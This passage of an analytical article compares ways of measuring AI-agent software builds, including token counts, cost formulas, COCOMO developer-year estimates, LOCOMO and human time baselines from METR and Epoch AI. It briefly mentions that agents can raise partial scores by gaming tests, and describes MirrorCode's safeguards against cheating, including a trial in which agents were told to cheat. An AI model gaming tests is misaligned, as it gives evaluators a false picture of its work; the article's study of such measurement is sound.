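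The success rate understates what the agents built, because an attempt must pass every required test to count. On the benchmark's C compiler task, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests, and it scored zero. Carlini's compiler, which passed 99 percent of tests on most suites, would probably have failed under this rule too. Partial scores would be more useful for judging what a given number of tokens produced, though Desai and colleagues warn that agents can raise them by gaming the tests.

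The relation between tokens and output is also weak when people direct the agents. Agarwal and colleagues matched the tokens that 404 engineers at JetBrains used over five weeks with their commits, or recorded sets of code changes. They compared each engineer's weeks with one another so that differences in role and habits between engineers would not distort the result. They estimated an exponent of 0.26 for tokens on commits, so a week with twice an engineer's usual commits used about 2^0.26, or 1.2, times the usual tokens. A week with twice the usual tokens had about 10 percent more commits. If tokens tracked output closely, both figures would be near double.

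Commits are a noisy measure of work, and the noise makes the relation between work and tokens look weaker than it is. Even when the researchers used the number of changed lines to correct for this, doubling the commits went with only about 40 percent more tokens. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (the 90th percentile) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users (the 10th). The engineers chose how much to use the agents, so the study shows an association, not what would happen if a company made them use more.

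Tokens that don't lead to a commit are not necessarily wasted. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to two fifths of the tokens did not vary with the week's commits, and in a company survey most technical staff reported using the agents for analysis, research or planning as well as code. Staff also reported that they most commonly lost time to wrong or low-quality answers. A token count cannot distinguish a useful investigation from an abandoned one. This also applies to autonomous builds, where agents read code, run tests and try designs that never reach the final version.

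### Estimating a bill in advance

If identical tasks used similar numbers of tokens, a team could price a build before starting it. El-Ramly proposes a formula for this. The total cost is the sum of model fees, the time people spend reviewing and correcting, and the machines that run the tools. The model fees for one task are

(input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × RF × CF

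where the prices already include any cache discount. RF, the revision factor, is 1 + r × n, with r the share of results that reviewers or tests reject and n the average number of extra attempts after a rejection. CF, the context factor, allows for the growing conversation. It rises in a straight line from about 1 for the first task in a project to 1 + α for the last, where α is a number each team has to estimate from its own records.

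In El-Ramly's example, a complex feature takes about 25 agent actions and an initial estimate of 3 million input and 800,000 output tokens. Reviewers reject 45 percent of results, and each rejection requires 1.8 further attempts, which multiplies token use by 1.81 (RF). A further factor of 1.4 (CF) raises the totals to 7.6 million input and 2.03 million output tokens, which cost $35.48 at $2 and $10 per million. One hour of review plus the expected rework, both at $50 an hour, adds $117.50, more than three quarters of the total cost. The $44 and $20,000 figures exclude the cost of people's time.

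El-Ramly chose all these inputs for illustration and has not tested the model on a real project. Some look wrong for long builds. Output is 21 percent of the tokens in the example, but 0.5 percent in SWE-Marathon and 1.5 percent in jcc. A CF of 1.4 is much too low for a long session that keeps its whole history. The 400-step session in the first table would need a CF of about 19, even if the estimate for every step already included the opening prompt. The formula also multiplies output by CF, although a longer history gives the model more to read and not necessarily more to write.

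Even a better formula would leave a wide margin of error. El-Ramly cites research in which one model's token use varied by a factor of up to 30 between runs of the same coding task. Huang and colleagues built jcc once with each model, and Carlini reports one run with Opus 4.6, so a second run of any of these builds could cost a very different amount. El-Ramly suggests that a forecast should give a range of costs with probabilities instead of a single figure.

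Prices add to the uncertainty because the same tokens can cost different amounts at different times. The $2 and $10 in El-Ramly's example were promotional prices for Claude Sonnet 5 that ran until 31 August 2026. A cost reported only in dollars is therefore hard to compare with the cost of a build from a few months later. If a report gives the fresh input, cached input and output tokens for each model, readers can recalculate the cost using prices from any date. This is the strongest argument for publishing token counts, even though they are a poor measure of what a build achieved.

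### Tokens per accepted change

Wang and Liu prefer to count accepted changes because agents can now produce changes faster than people can check and integrate them. In their example, an online shop records an order as "cancelled" both when a customer cancels it and when the payment times out. Agents can quickly add a separate "expired" status throughout the code, but someone still has to decide what happens when a payment arrives after the order has expired, and whether older versions of the software can handle the new status. The agents have already used tokens on the change, but it doesn't become part of the product until someone with the authority to accept it does so.

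For tokens, this means dividing all the tokens a project used, including those used on rejected attempts, by the number of changes it accepted. Wasted tokens then make a project look less efficient, whereas in a raw total they make it look bigger. jcc used 4.2 billion tokens, and the code from 929 of its agent episodes survives, so it used 4.5 million tokens, or about 5 cents, per surviving episode.

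The ratio depends heavily on who accepts the changes. In Genesis, a parent agent reviewed each change. In Carlini's build, every agent merged its own work, so a count of merged changes would include code that no other agent had reviewed. Wang and Liu intend a stricter standard than either, and they present their framework as hypotheses that others still need to test.

Tokens per change also depend on the size of the changes. An agent that splits one piece of work into ten small changes uses a tenth of the tokens per change without being any more efficient. Agarwal and colleagues advise companies not to divide tokens by commits or merged changes when they judge how efficiently engineers use agents. An engineer who makes twice the usual commits in a week uses about 1.2 times the usual tokens, so tokens per commit fall by 40 percent and the engineer looks more efficient because the week was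 busy. In weeks when engineers used a newly released model, they used about 45 percent more tokens for the same number of commits, so a model release can also raise tokens per commit.

These objections are weaker when the task stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues cite a comparison that changed only the harness and kept the feature, its acceptance rule and the model constant. The cost per merged feature still varied about 2.5-fold, a difference that a team choosing a harness could act on.

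## Developer-years calculated from lines of code

Hours, tokens and fees measure what a build used. The quickest way to estimate how much human work the same software would have taken is to count its lines of code and apply a formula called COCOMO (the Constructive Cost Model). Free tools do both steps in seconds.

The software engineer Barry Boehm developed COCOMO in the late 1970s and published it in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). He fitted it to the records of 63 completed projects, so it describes how much code human teams of that time delivered per month of work. Boehm later led work on a successor, COCOMO II. According to the University of Southern California's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual*, the original suited custom software written to a specification, but worked less well for business software, object-oriented software, and products assembled largely from ready-made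 parts.

The basic version needs only the number of lines:

person-months = 2.4 × KSLOC^1.05

KSLOC is the number of source lines in thousands. For 100,000 lines, 100^1.05 is about 126, so the formula gives 302 person-months, or 25 developer-years. Because the exponent is above 1, a program twice as long takes 2.07 times the effort. A second formula estimates the calendar time in months as 2.5 × person-months^0.38. For 100,000 lines this is 22 months, which implies an average team of 14.

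These constants apply to "organic" projects, in which a small team solves a familiar kind of problem. The constants are 3.0 and 1.12 for "semi-detached" projects, which are less familiar and need more experience, and 3.6 and 1.20 for "embedded" projects, the most complex class. A 100,000-line program would take 43 developer-years in the semi-detached class and 75 in the embedded class. Classifying the same program as embedded instead of organic triples the estimate.

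### What the tools print

Two line counters, David Wheeler's SLOCCount and Ben Boyter's scc, use the organic formula unless the user chooses other constants. According to the *SLOCCount User's Guide*, most software is organic, and the basic formula needs only the line count. scc's documentation, *Sloc Cloc and Code (scc)*, lists compilers as an example of semi-detached projects, but scc still prints the organic estimate for a compiler by default because it does not classify programs.

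Boyter (2026), in *Sloc Cloc and Code*, ran scc on the C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote. The tool estimated a development cost of $5,854,479, a schedule of 26.92 months and a team of 19.32 people. Multiplying the last two gives 520 person-months, or 43 developer-years. The dollar figure is the number of developer-years multiplied by about $135,000, so it adds no information. The $135,000 comes from SLOCCount, which multiplied the average US programmer's salary in 2000 ($56,286) by 2.4 to cover overheads. scc still used the same salary in 2026.

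The table gives the formula's results for several programs, mostly using line counts from their builders. The last row is for the browser repository of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, and includes files that Cursor's agents did not write.

| Program | Lines | Developer-years, organic (default) | Developer-years, semi-detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| gotree | 16,000 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| CompCert, first version | 42,000 | 10 | 16 |
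| GLM 5.2's C compiler | 94,253 | 24 | 41 |
| Carlini's C compiler, as announced | 100,000 | 25 | 43 |
| CompCert 3.17, in Rocq | 149,038 | 38 | 68 |
| jcc | 219,676 | 58 | 105 |
| CompCert 3.17, ported to Lean | 391,963 | 106 | 201 |
| Cursor's browser, as announced | 1.3 million | 372 | 768 |
| Cursor's browser, whole repository | 3.16 million | 946 | 2,078 |

CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program does, is the only one of these programs with a record of how long people took to write it. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first verified version had 42,000 lines in the proof language Rocq and took about three person-years. The formula gives 10 person-years, or 16 with the class that scc's documentation suggests for compilers.

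Highly skilled developers could explain part of that gap. A more detailed version of COCOMO multiplies the estimate by 0.70 if the programmers are at the 90th percentile of ability and by 1.42 if they are at the 15th. The multipliers for analysts, who work out what the software should do, are 0.71 and 1.46. Together, these multipliers can change the estimate fourfold for the same code, so an estimate in developer-years also depends on how skilled it assumes the developers are.

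The formula gives 3.7 years for gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, while an expert guess for rebuilding it is 2 to 17 weeks. Rebuilding a program doesn't include deciding what it should do, but even 17 weeks is less than a tenth of the formula's estimate.

### Longer code gets a larger estimate

The formula gives a longer program a higher estimate even when it does no more than a shorter one. GLM 5.2's compiler and jcc tied on c-testsuite, but the estimate is 24 developer-years for GLM 5.2's compiler and 58 for jcc. jcc may do things that c-testsuite doesn't check, but its length alone isn't evidence that it does.

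The two versions of CompCert 3.17 are a better test because they are supposed to do the same job. Agents directed by one expert translated the compiler's verified core from Rocq into Lean, and the code grew to 2.6 times its original length. The estimate rose from 38 to 106 developer-years. Some of the extra lines reflect real work, since the agents had to rebuild supporting lemmas that Lean's libraries lacked. But the port's main correctness theorem has the same scope as the original's, and it would be strange to conclude that the translation contains 68 more years of human work than the original.

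Translating code into another language can also reduce the number of lines, which lowers the estimate. When Huang and colleagues had Genesis rewrite parts of MESA, a Fortran program for simulating stars, 139,414 lines of Fortran became 89,946 lines of Rust, and the estimate fell from 36 developer-years to 23. Part of the reduction comes from missing functionality, because the Rust version covers only selected functions of some modules.

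### What counts as a line

Different counters can give different totals for the same code. SLOCCount and scc leave out blank lines and comments, as COCOMO users normally do. Huang and colleagues include both in their count for jcc, as do Wang and colleagues for the Lean version of CompCert. By scc's count, 23 percent of the Rust lines in Carlini's compiler were blank or comments. If the share is the same in jcc, it has about 169,000 lines of code, and its estimate falls from 58 developer-years to 44.

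Line counts can also include documentation. Of the 167,749 lines behind scc's estimate of 43 developer-years for Carlini's compiler, 14,489 are Markdown, a format for notes and documentation. The Rust code alone would give 37 developer-years, and Carlini's announced figure of 100,000 lines gives 25. Boyter suspects that the announced figure leaves out tests and other material the agents wrote. Counting all the text files in jcc's repository, 248,989 lines, raises its estimate from 58 to 66 developer-years.

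The tools also differ in how they count copied and generated files. SLOCCount counts identical files once and tries to skip files that a program generated. scc counts both unless the user tells it not to. An agent briefly added 74,107 generated lines to jcc by mistake, and counting them would have raised the estimate by at least 18 developer-years.

scc can also count unique lines, so that a line appearing a hundred times counts once. In its documentation's example, the C files of the database program Redis have 267,353 lines, of which 149,892 are unique. This corrects for repetition within a project but not for code that someone copied in from another project, because each of those lines may appear only once.

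Copied code affects the estimate most for Cursor's browser. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a Cursor executive described about 1.3 million lines written over six days. The repository holds 3.16 million lines in Rust files, including other projects' code, test data, the agents' scratch folders and generated documentation. The two counts give 372 and 946 developer-years, so the choice of which folders to count changes the estimate by 574 developer-years.

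The Software Improvement Group, a software analysis firm, estimated the 3.16 million lines at roughly 110 person-years, about a ninth of COCOMO's figure. Its estimate also includes the copied material. It implies about 28,700 lines per person-year, while COCOMO implies about 3,300 for a program of that size. The firm scored the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, and a maintainer of the browser engine Servo called it "a tangle of spaghetti". COCOMO's estimate would be the same for an equally long browser that was easy to maintain.

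### What a COCOMO developer-year includes

COCOMO's person-months cover design, testing, documentation and project management as well as coding. The *SLOCCount User's Guide* cites Boehm's finding that writing code and testing individual units takes 36 percent of the effort in a 128,000-line project, and a larger share in smaller ones. The guide suggests that about half of this goes to unit testing. If the same shares held for jcc, about 10 of its 58 developer-years would be for writing code.

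The 58 years therefore include more than the time programmers would spend coding. The Genesis agents also did some of the other work. They divided the compiler into modules, wrote 2,904 unit tests, and left 17,005 lines of Markdown. A fair comparison would count the human effort for these tasks but exclude work that operators had already done, such as choosing the tests and writing the specification, and work that nobody did, such as finding out what users need. The total line count can't separate these kinds of work.

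COCOMO II addresses several of these weaknesses. It replaces the three project classes with five ratings that set the exponent. The ratings cover how familiar the project is, how flexible its requirements are, how much design risk the team has resolved, how well the team works together, and how mature its working process is. COCOMO II also adjusts the line count for reused and converted code, which would help with the CompCert port and Cursor's browser. It counts logical lines (statements), so a statement spread over three lines counts once.

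These corrections require someone to rate each project on factors such as team cohesion, and it isn't obvious what team cohesion means for 1,019 short agent episodes. They also require a count of logical lines, which SLOCCount can't produce, so it still uses the original COCOMO.

### How much agent-written code survives

Agents write many lines that never become part of a project. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers of open-source software worked with coding agents, and traced whether each line an agent wrote ended up in a commit. Only 59.4 percent of the agents' code did. Users decided not to commit most of the rest. The committed share rises to 65.4 percent if lines that an agent replaced itself are excluded.

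COCOMO's input should be the lines a team delivered, because the person-months in Boehm's records already include time spent on code that people later threw away. A company that counted every line its agents wrote would report about 1.7 times as many lines as were committed, which would raise the COCOMO estimate by about the same factor. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the lines in jcc's finished repository.

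The 59.4 percent may not apply to autonomous builds, because the developers in the study had opted in to a logging tool and they watched and corrected the agents. In sessions where agents wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, 65.0 percent of their lines survived, perhaps because the agents wrote better code or because users checked it less carefully. An automated scan found that commits from these sessions introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. Reaching a commit is therefore a weak sign that code is good, and the study doesn't show how long committed code stayed in the project.

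Per 100 committed lines, the same sessions used a median of 2.7 million tokens and cost a median of $2.71. jcc used about 1.9 million tokens per 100 lines of finished Rust, so its token use per line was not unusual, although the cost was only about two cents.

### The case for using the formula anyway

COCOMO is easy to apply because it needs neither a record of the build nor an expert. Anyone using the same files and settings will get the same answer, which is rarely true of human estimates. Boyter describes COCOMO as inaccurate but includes it because he wanted to, and the *SLOCCount User's Guide* warns users to treat its results as estimates, "not grand truths".

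A University of Pittsburgh course page, *COCOMO*, cites a formula that Walston and Felix fitted to IBM projects, 5.25 × S^0.91, where S is the program's size. With S in thousands of lines, it gives 59 developer-years for jcc, almost the same as COCOMO's 58. This suggests that both formulas reflect how productive programmers were when the formulas were developed. It doesn't show how long people would need today to write a compiler that does what jcc does.

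The comparisons in this section only partly support another defense of the formula, that it is accurate to within a factor of ten. COCOMO was about 3 times too high for the first version of CompCert, 9 times higher than the Software Improvement Group's figure for the browser, and at least 11 times higher than the guess for gotree. Only the CompCert comparison uses recorded human time. The formula is safer for comparing versions of one program in one language, with the same counter and settings, because many of the errors then affect both results equally.

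### LOCOMO and the cost of writing the code again

Boyter added a second formula to scc, the LLM Output Cost Model (LOCOMO), for code that a language model writes. It estimates the cost of using a model to reproduce a known program. This is a machine cost, so it can't replace an estimate of developer-years.

LOCOMO starts with the number of lines and a complexity score c, which is the number of branches, loops and similar constructs that scc finds per line of code. With the default settings, the calculation is approximately

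cycles = 1.5 + 2√c

output tokens = lines × 10 × cycles

input tokens = lines × 20 × (1 + 5√c) × cycles

A cycle is one attempt at writing the code. For Carlini's compiler, c is about 0.21, which gives 2.4 cycles, 26.5 million input tokens and 4.0 million output tokens. At scc's preset prices for a large model, $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, these tokens would cost $387. Carlini spent just under $20,000, about 50 times as much.

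Boyter then set the number of cycles to 125 by dividing the project's 2,000 sessions by its 16 agents. The result was $20,043, very close to the real bill. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because Boyter chose the setting after he knew the cost, and there is no reason the number of sessions per agent should equal the number of times a model writes each line. The formula also gave 1.38 billion input and 210 million output tokens, while Carlini reported 2 billion and 140 million. At the Claude Opus 4.7 list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, LOCOMO's tokens would cost about $12,100.

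The original estimate of $387 was so low because LOCOMO assumes the finished program is already known. According to scc's documentation, creating something new can cost orders of magnitude more because of exploration, wrong turns and debugging. For example, jcc's agents wrote 292 output tokens for each line of Rust in the final compiler, while LOCOMO assumes about 10 per line for each attempt. The other tokens went to planning, running commands, writing tests and notes, reporting to other agents, and discarded code.

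LOCOMO also estimates the time people need to review the code. Its default is 0.6 seconds per line, or 28 hours for Carlini's compiler. The documentation calls this default "intentionally optimistic" and suggests up to ten times as long for critical code.

### Function points

Function points are an older alternative that measures what a program does for its users instead of how long its code is. An analyst lists the program's inputs, outputs, queries, stored data and data shared with other programs, and gives each item points according to its complexity. Suppose a small program for tracking orders has ten inputs worth 4 points each, five outputs worth 5 each, and three sets of stored data worth 10 each. It has 95 function points, whether someone writes it in 2,000 lines or 20,000.

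Counting function points instead of lines removes the reward for long code. It would also give similar scores to compilers that agents build from the same specification, if they complete the same functions. But the method suits compilers poorly, because most of the difficulty is in analysis and optimisation that the user never sees. The user sees only the source files and options that go in and the program or error message that comes out. Function points also require a person to judge each item, so two analysts may disagree, and no tool can produce them as easily as a line count.

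Function points still need to be converted into working time. *Estimating Software Development Effort*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), divides a program's size by a rate, such as the number of function points or source lines a developer produces in a month. The rate depends on the type of program, the language, the developers' ability, and whether the code is new, reused or generated. GAO prefers a rate from similar past projects and warns that an industry average adds uncertainty.

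The assumed rate of writing code can affect the estimate more than the choice between lines and function points. SLOCCount lets users replace COCOMO's constants with their own, and its guide gives the example of a team that writes 2,000 lines a month at any project size. At that rate, jcc would take about nine developer-years instead of 58.

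## Developer time estimated from people and past projects

Human-equivalent effort is counterfactual because it describes work that people never did. To estimate it, someone has to decide how skilled the people are, how well they know the project, which tools and materials they may use, and when their work counts as finished. A line counter can output a number of developer-years without anyone specifying these things.

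### How the conditions change the answer

gotree, the toolkit for evolutionary trees, shows how much these decisions matter. It is one of 25 programs in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR. Agents in MirrorCode rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The estimate of 2 to 17 weeks for rebuilding gotree is Epoch AI's, for an engineer without AI. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours. The table starts from 240 hours (six weeks), which is three times the low end and about a third of the high end, and changes one condition at a time.

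| Condition that changes | Hours |
|---|---|
| None: a skilled engineer who is new to gotree and has neither AI nor the source code reproduces the output of every command | 240 |
| The engineer already maintains gotree | 13–48 |
| The engineer may use a coding agent | 18–160 |
| The engineer may copy the original source code | under 1 |
| The engineer rebuilds only 10 of 40 equally hard commands | 60 |
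| The engineer also documents the code and tidies it for other developers, which takes half as long again | 360 |

The last two figures are assumptions, and the two ranges use ratios from other work. The table therefore shows only how sensitive the answer is to these inputs.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used issues from METR's own code to compare engineers who knew the program with skilled contractors who didn't. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers had taken to fix the same issues. A missing-file error took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before anyone could merge it, so matching the maintainer's standard would have taken even longer.

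These were small jobs, and the contractors probably spent much of their time learning the code and its tools. Someone who worked on gotree for six weeks would learn it along the way, so knowing it beforehand would probably save less than the table suggests.

The range for coding agents comes from METR's estimate that seven of its staff finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code as they would have without it. Human-equivalent effort excludes AI by definition, but researchers sometimes let people use it when timing them. For example, people could use AI tools on the seven eight-hour machine-learning tasks in METR's suite that come from a benchmark called RE-Bench.

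Access to the source code changes the estimate most, because an engineer who has the code can copy it. MirrorCode withholds the source from agents for this reason. Outside a benchmark, though, developers often reuse existing software. Anyone who needs a C compiler can install Clang, so jcc did not save anyone the effort of writing a compiler by hand.

In a survey of its own employees, Anthropic found that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude was on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making nice-to-have tools. For such a task, the human-equivalent effort may be weeks while the human time saved is zero. METR (2026) similarly argues that, across whole occupations, people shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, so the time saved on those tasks overstates the overall gain.

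### Timing people

The most direct method is to time people doing the task, which gives a human baseline. For METR's original suite of about 170 tasks, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On tasks longer than a minute, these people were contractors in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They worked in the same environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

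METR then needs one length for each task. It uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is

(t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

for n people with times t₁ to tₙ. If three people take 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.7 because the slowest person pulls it up. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because most people's times cluster while a few are much longer, and because it better predicts which tasks models complete. Using the ordinary average would lengthen the tasks by about 25 percent, according to METR (2026).

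The ordinary average is better for pricing a build, because a company that hired these three people would pay for 11 hours, not 7.5 (three times 2.5).

Leaving out failures has a larger effect. Suppose six people attempt a task. Three finish after 2, 3 and 4 hours, and three give up after 8. The geometric mean of the successes is 2.9 hours. If the three who gave up had continued until they finished, the geometric mean for all six would be at least 4.8 hours. The six people spent a total of 33 hours to produce three finished results, or 11 hours per result.

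Excluding tasks that take seconds, 286 of the 558 attempts in METR's data succeeded. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, the contributor objects that averaging only the successes makes the times too short. Kwa and colleagues agree, and think the effect is strongest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

They left the failures out for two reasons. Estimating how the chance of success rises with time would have required many more attempts at every task, and many people failed for reasons that would not apply to a model. Some lacked the expertise, and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. METR's payment scheme made this worse, because a contractor could earn more by guessing or giving up early and moving on to an easier task.

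METR's reasons for excluding failed human attempts make sense for measuring task difficulty. They are weaker for estimating how much human work a build replaces, because real projects also lose time to people who lack the expertise or give up. Counting all the hours spent on failed attempts would overstate the work, though, because the pay scheme caused some of the failures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for keeping the human failures and comparing models with the success rates people achieved, despite the flaws in the incentives.

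Timing people also becomes impractical as tasks get longer. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, but it timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Kwa and colleagues value an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on a Google engineer's salary. At that rate, timing one engineer on gotree would cost between $11,500 and $98,000, and would not show how much completion times vary between people.

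### MirrorCode and expert judgement

Timing people is expensive, so most figures for multi-day builds are based on someone's judgement. MirrorCode is useful here because it defines the task far more precisely than an announcement does. The agent must design its own version of an existing program, using the documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. Epoch AI then runs hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent has never seen, and the new program must exactly match the original's output on all of them.

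These rules prevent most shortcuts. The agent has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code. A program that stores the answers to the example tests fails on the hidden ones, and one that secretly calls the original fails because Epoch AI removes the original before scoring. Epoch AI also explicitly told agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current set-up.

The public leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large programs. Agents write each program in two languages, usually Go and the less common Ada, with three attempts per language. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Epoch AI reports that no model has fully solved the benchmark.

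Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take a human developer 80 to 680 working hours, or 2 to 17 weeks, which is about 6 to 49 times as long. Counting nights and weekends, 2 to 17 weeks is 336 to 2,856 hours, or 24 to 204 times as long.

The top of the human estimate is 8.5 times the bottom, and Epoch AI's description of the benchmark does not explain how the researchers made the estimate. The researchers also estimate that the most complex programs would take a person months, though Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the hardest ones at "weeks to months". Epoch AI does not say whether the engineer must pass every test. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on a command for editing dates, so they did not solve the task under the benchmark's rule. A person might spend days finding such a fault,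 or never notice it.

The original programs are open-source, so a model has probably seen their code in training, while the imagined engineer has not. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs without showing any, and failed on others that they seemed to remember. Memory therefore can't explain all of the results, but it could still have helped with gotree, which would make the comparison too favourable to the model.

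Kwa and colleagues compared expert time estimates with measured times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in open-source software. Reviewers had sorted its tasks by how long an engineer would need after a few hours of getting to know the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks that the reviewers had put at under 15 minutes. On two tasks in the one-to-four-hour group, they took two to three hours, as predicted. The sample is tiny, and part of the gap on short tasks arises because the contractors had not had those few hours with the code.

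### Asking a language model

A cheaper method is to describe the finished work to a model and ask how long a person would have needed. WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, used this method because paying people to solve the tasks would have cost too much. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 estimated how long a median AI researcher without AI would take to reach each of five scores on every task. The prompt described the researcher's computer and skills and included examples of code that had earned various scores.

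The four models' time estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator predicted times for three tasks before he saw the models' estimates. His were shorter, by a factor of 3 for the lowest score and 8 for the highest. He thinks the models underrate how inventive people become when they have weeks. For example, a person could label the data by hand or work out how it was generated. Nobody timed a researcher on any of the tasks, so his guesses could be as wrong as the models'.

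Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations took with AI and how long they would have taken without it. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that using Claude shortened them by about 80 percent. The study leaves out work that people did outside the conversation, such as checking an answer before using it, so the true saving is probably smaller.

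Anthropic compared Claude's estimates of how long software tasks take with the times recorded in Jira, a program that software teams use to track their work. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation with recorded times was 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude's estimates and 0.67 for the developers' own. Claude's estimates therefore accounted for a little over a fifth of the variation in recorded times on that scale, and the developers' for just under half. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

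METR (2026) obtained better agreement by giving a model much more text. A METR researcher collected 5,305 logs of Claude Code sessions from seven colleagues. One model summarised each session and kept the code changes, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need for the successful part. Its instructions were to exclude failed requests, abandoned plans, the work of setting up agents, and bugs an agent had introduced and then fixed.

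The researcher compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 staff estimates. The two sets usually agreed within a factor of two or three, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5's estimates were longer in most cases, partly because it counted a session as successful when the user quit without complaining, and partly because it assumed a generic engineer, while METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in. Nobody redid the 34 jobs without AI, so these checks only compare one estimate with another.

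The exclusions matter a great deal for an autonomous build. Adding up a model's estimates of human time for all 1,019 agent episodes of the jcc build would include time for repeated attempts, management by parent agents and code that never became part of the compiler. Estimating the time for the finished compiler alone avoids this.

Epoch AI asked three models to estimate, from the finished code, how long each of 7,524 accepted changes to Codex would have taken an unaided person. The models ranked the changes in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The models could still share the same mistake, and Epoch AI had no timed work to check their estimates against.

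Epoch AI then added up the estimates by day for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, about 69 of 844 contributor-days (8.2 percent) contained more than 24 hours of estimated human work, compared with two of 101 (2.0 percent) a year earlier. The later figure is harder to dismiss as chance because it is based on more days.

Epoch AI calls these figures an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. It asked in its prompt how long a person would need to produce the exact code in each change. For jcc, the answer would include time for all the code the agents wrote, even code that a better programmer would have left out. This would reintroduce some of the bias towards long programs that makes COCOMO estimates unreliable. Asking how long a person would need to write any compiler that passes the same tests would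 remove the bias, but the model would have to estimate the time for a program that doesn't exist.

### Using the history of similar projects

Records of completed projects show the time people actually spent, including time on false starts that estimators tend to forget. According to Wang and colleagues, the first verified version of CompCert took three person-years of work spread over five calendar years. Treating the five years as five person-years would overstate the effort by two thirds.

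A past project's productivity rate gives a useful estimate only for a similar project, and CompCert is too different from jcc. CompCert's developers wrote about 14,000 lines per person-year. At that rate jcc would take about 16 developer-years, compared with 58 from COCOMO. But most of the work on CompCert went into its semantics and machine-checked proof, and jcc has no proof. A line of Rocq also takes a different amount of work from a line of Rust.

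Even for CompCert, the early record is a poor basis for estimating the effort behind the mature compiler. The 149,038 lines of version 3.17 would take 10.6 person-years at the original rate. That estimate leaves out code that developers wrote and later replaced, but people who extended the compiler could also build on a design that the first team had to invent.

The Lean port of CompCert shows how a past project's effort figure can give a misleading speed ratio. Agents finished the port in about six weeks. The original CompCert took three person-years, or 156 weeks, so the port looks 26 times as fast. But the agents started from a finished compiler and its proofs, which makes the ratio too high. They also ported a version three and a half times as long as the original, which makes the ratio too low, so nobody can tell from these figures how long a person would have needed for the port.

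### How badly people estimate

Expert estimates of a build depend on people judging how long work takes without AI, and METR's 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers gives reason to doubt that they can do this accurately. The developers listed tasks on projects they already knew, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. They expected AI to shorten the work by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20 percent. Recorded times were 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

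Suppose one of these tasks takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A developer who believes that AI saved 20 percent would estimate the unaided time at 149 minutes, which is about 50 percent too high. These developers knew their own code and had just done the work, so they were in a much better position to estimate than someone guessing how long a team would need to build a compiler.

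The trial is out of date as a measure of how AI affects developers. It covered tools from February to June 2025, and METR (2026) believes that developers have become faster with AI since then. In August 2025, METR began a second trial, which gathered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4 percent less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence of the size of the gain.

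The second trial was hard to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thinks the measured gain is probably too low. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

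The same reluctance will make it harder to obtain human baselines for autonomous builds, since these need people who will work without AI for weeks. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks that some developers do with AI and others without. For a program like gotree, researchers could use fixed tasks by timing several engineers on a few of its 40 commands, then scaling up the result. This estimate would omit the work of making all the commands fit together, but at least part of the 2-to-17-week range would rest on measured time.

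## Human work that went into the build

When agents carry out a build, people still specify the task, write or choose the tests, set up the harness, steer the agents, and review and repair the result. An estimate of human-equivalent effort leaves out this work, so it overstates how much time the build saved.

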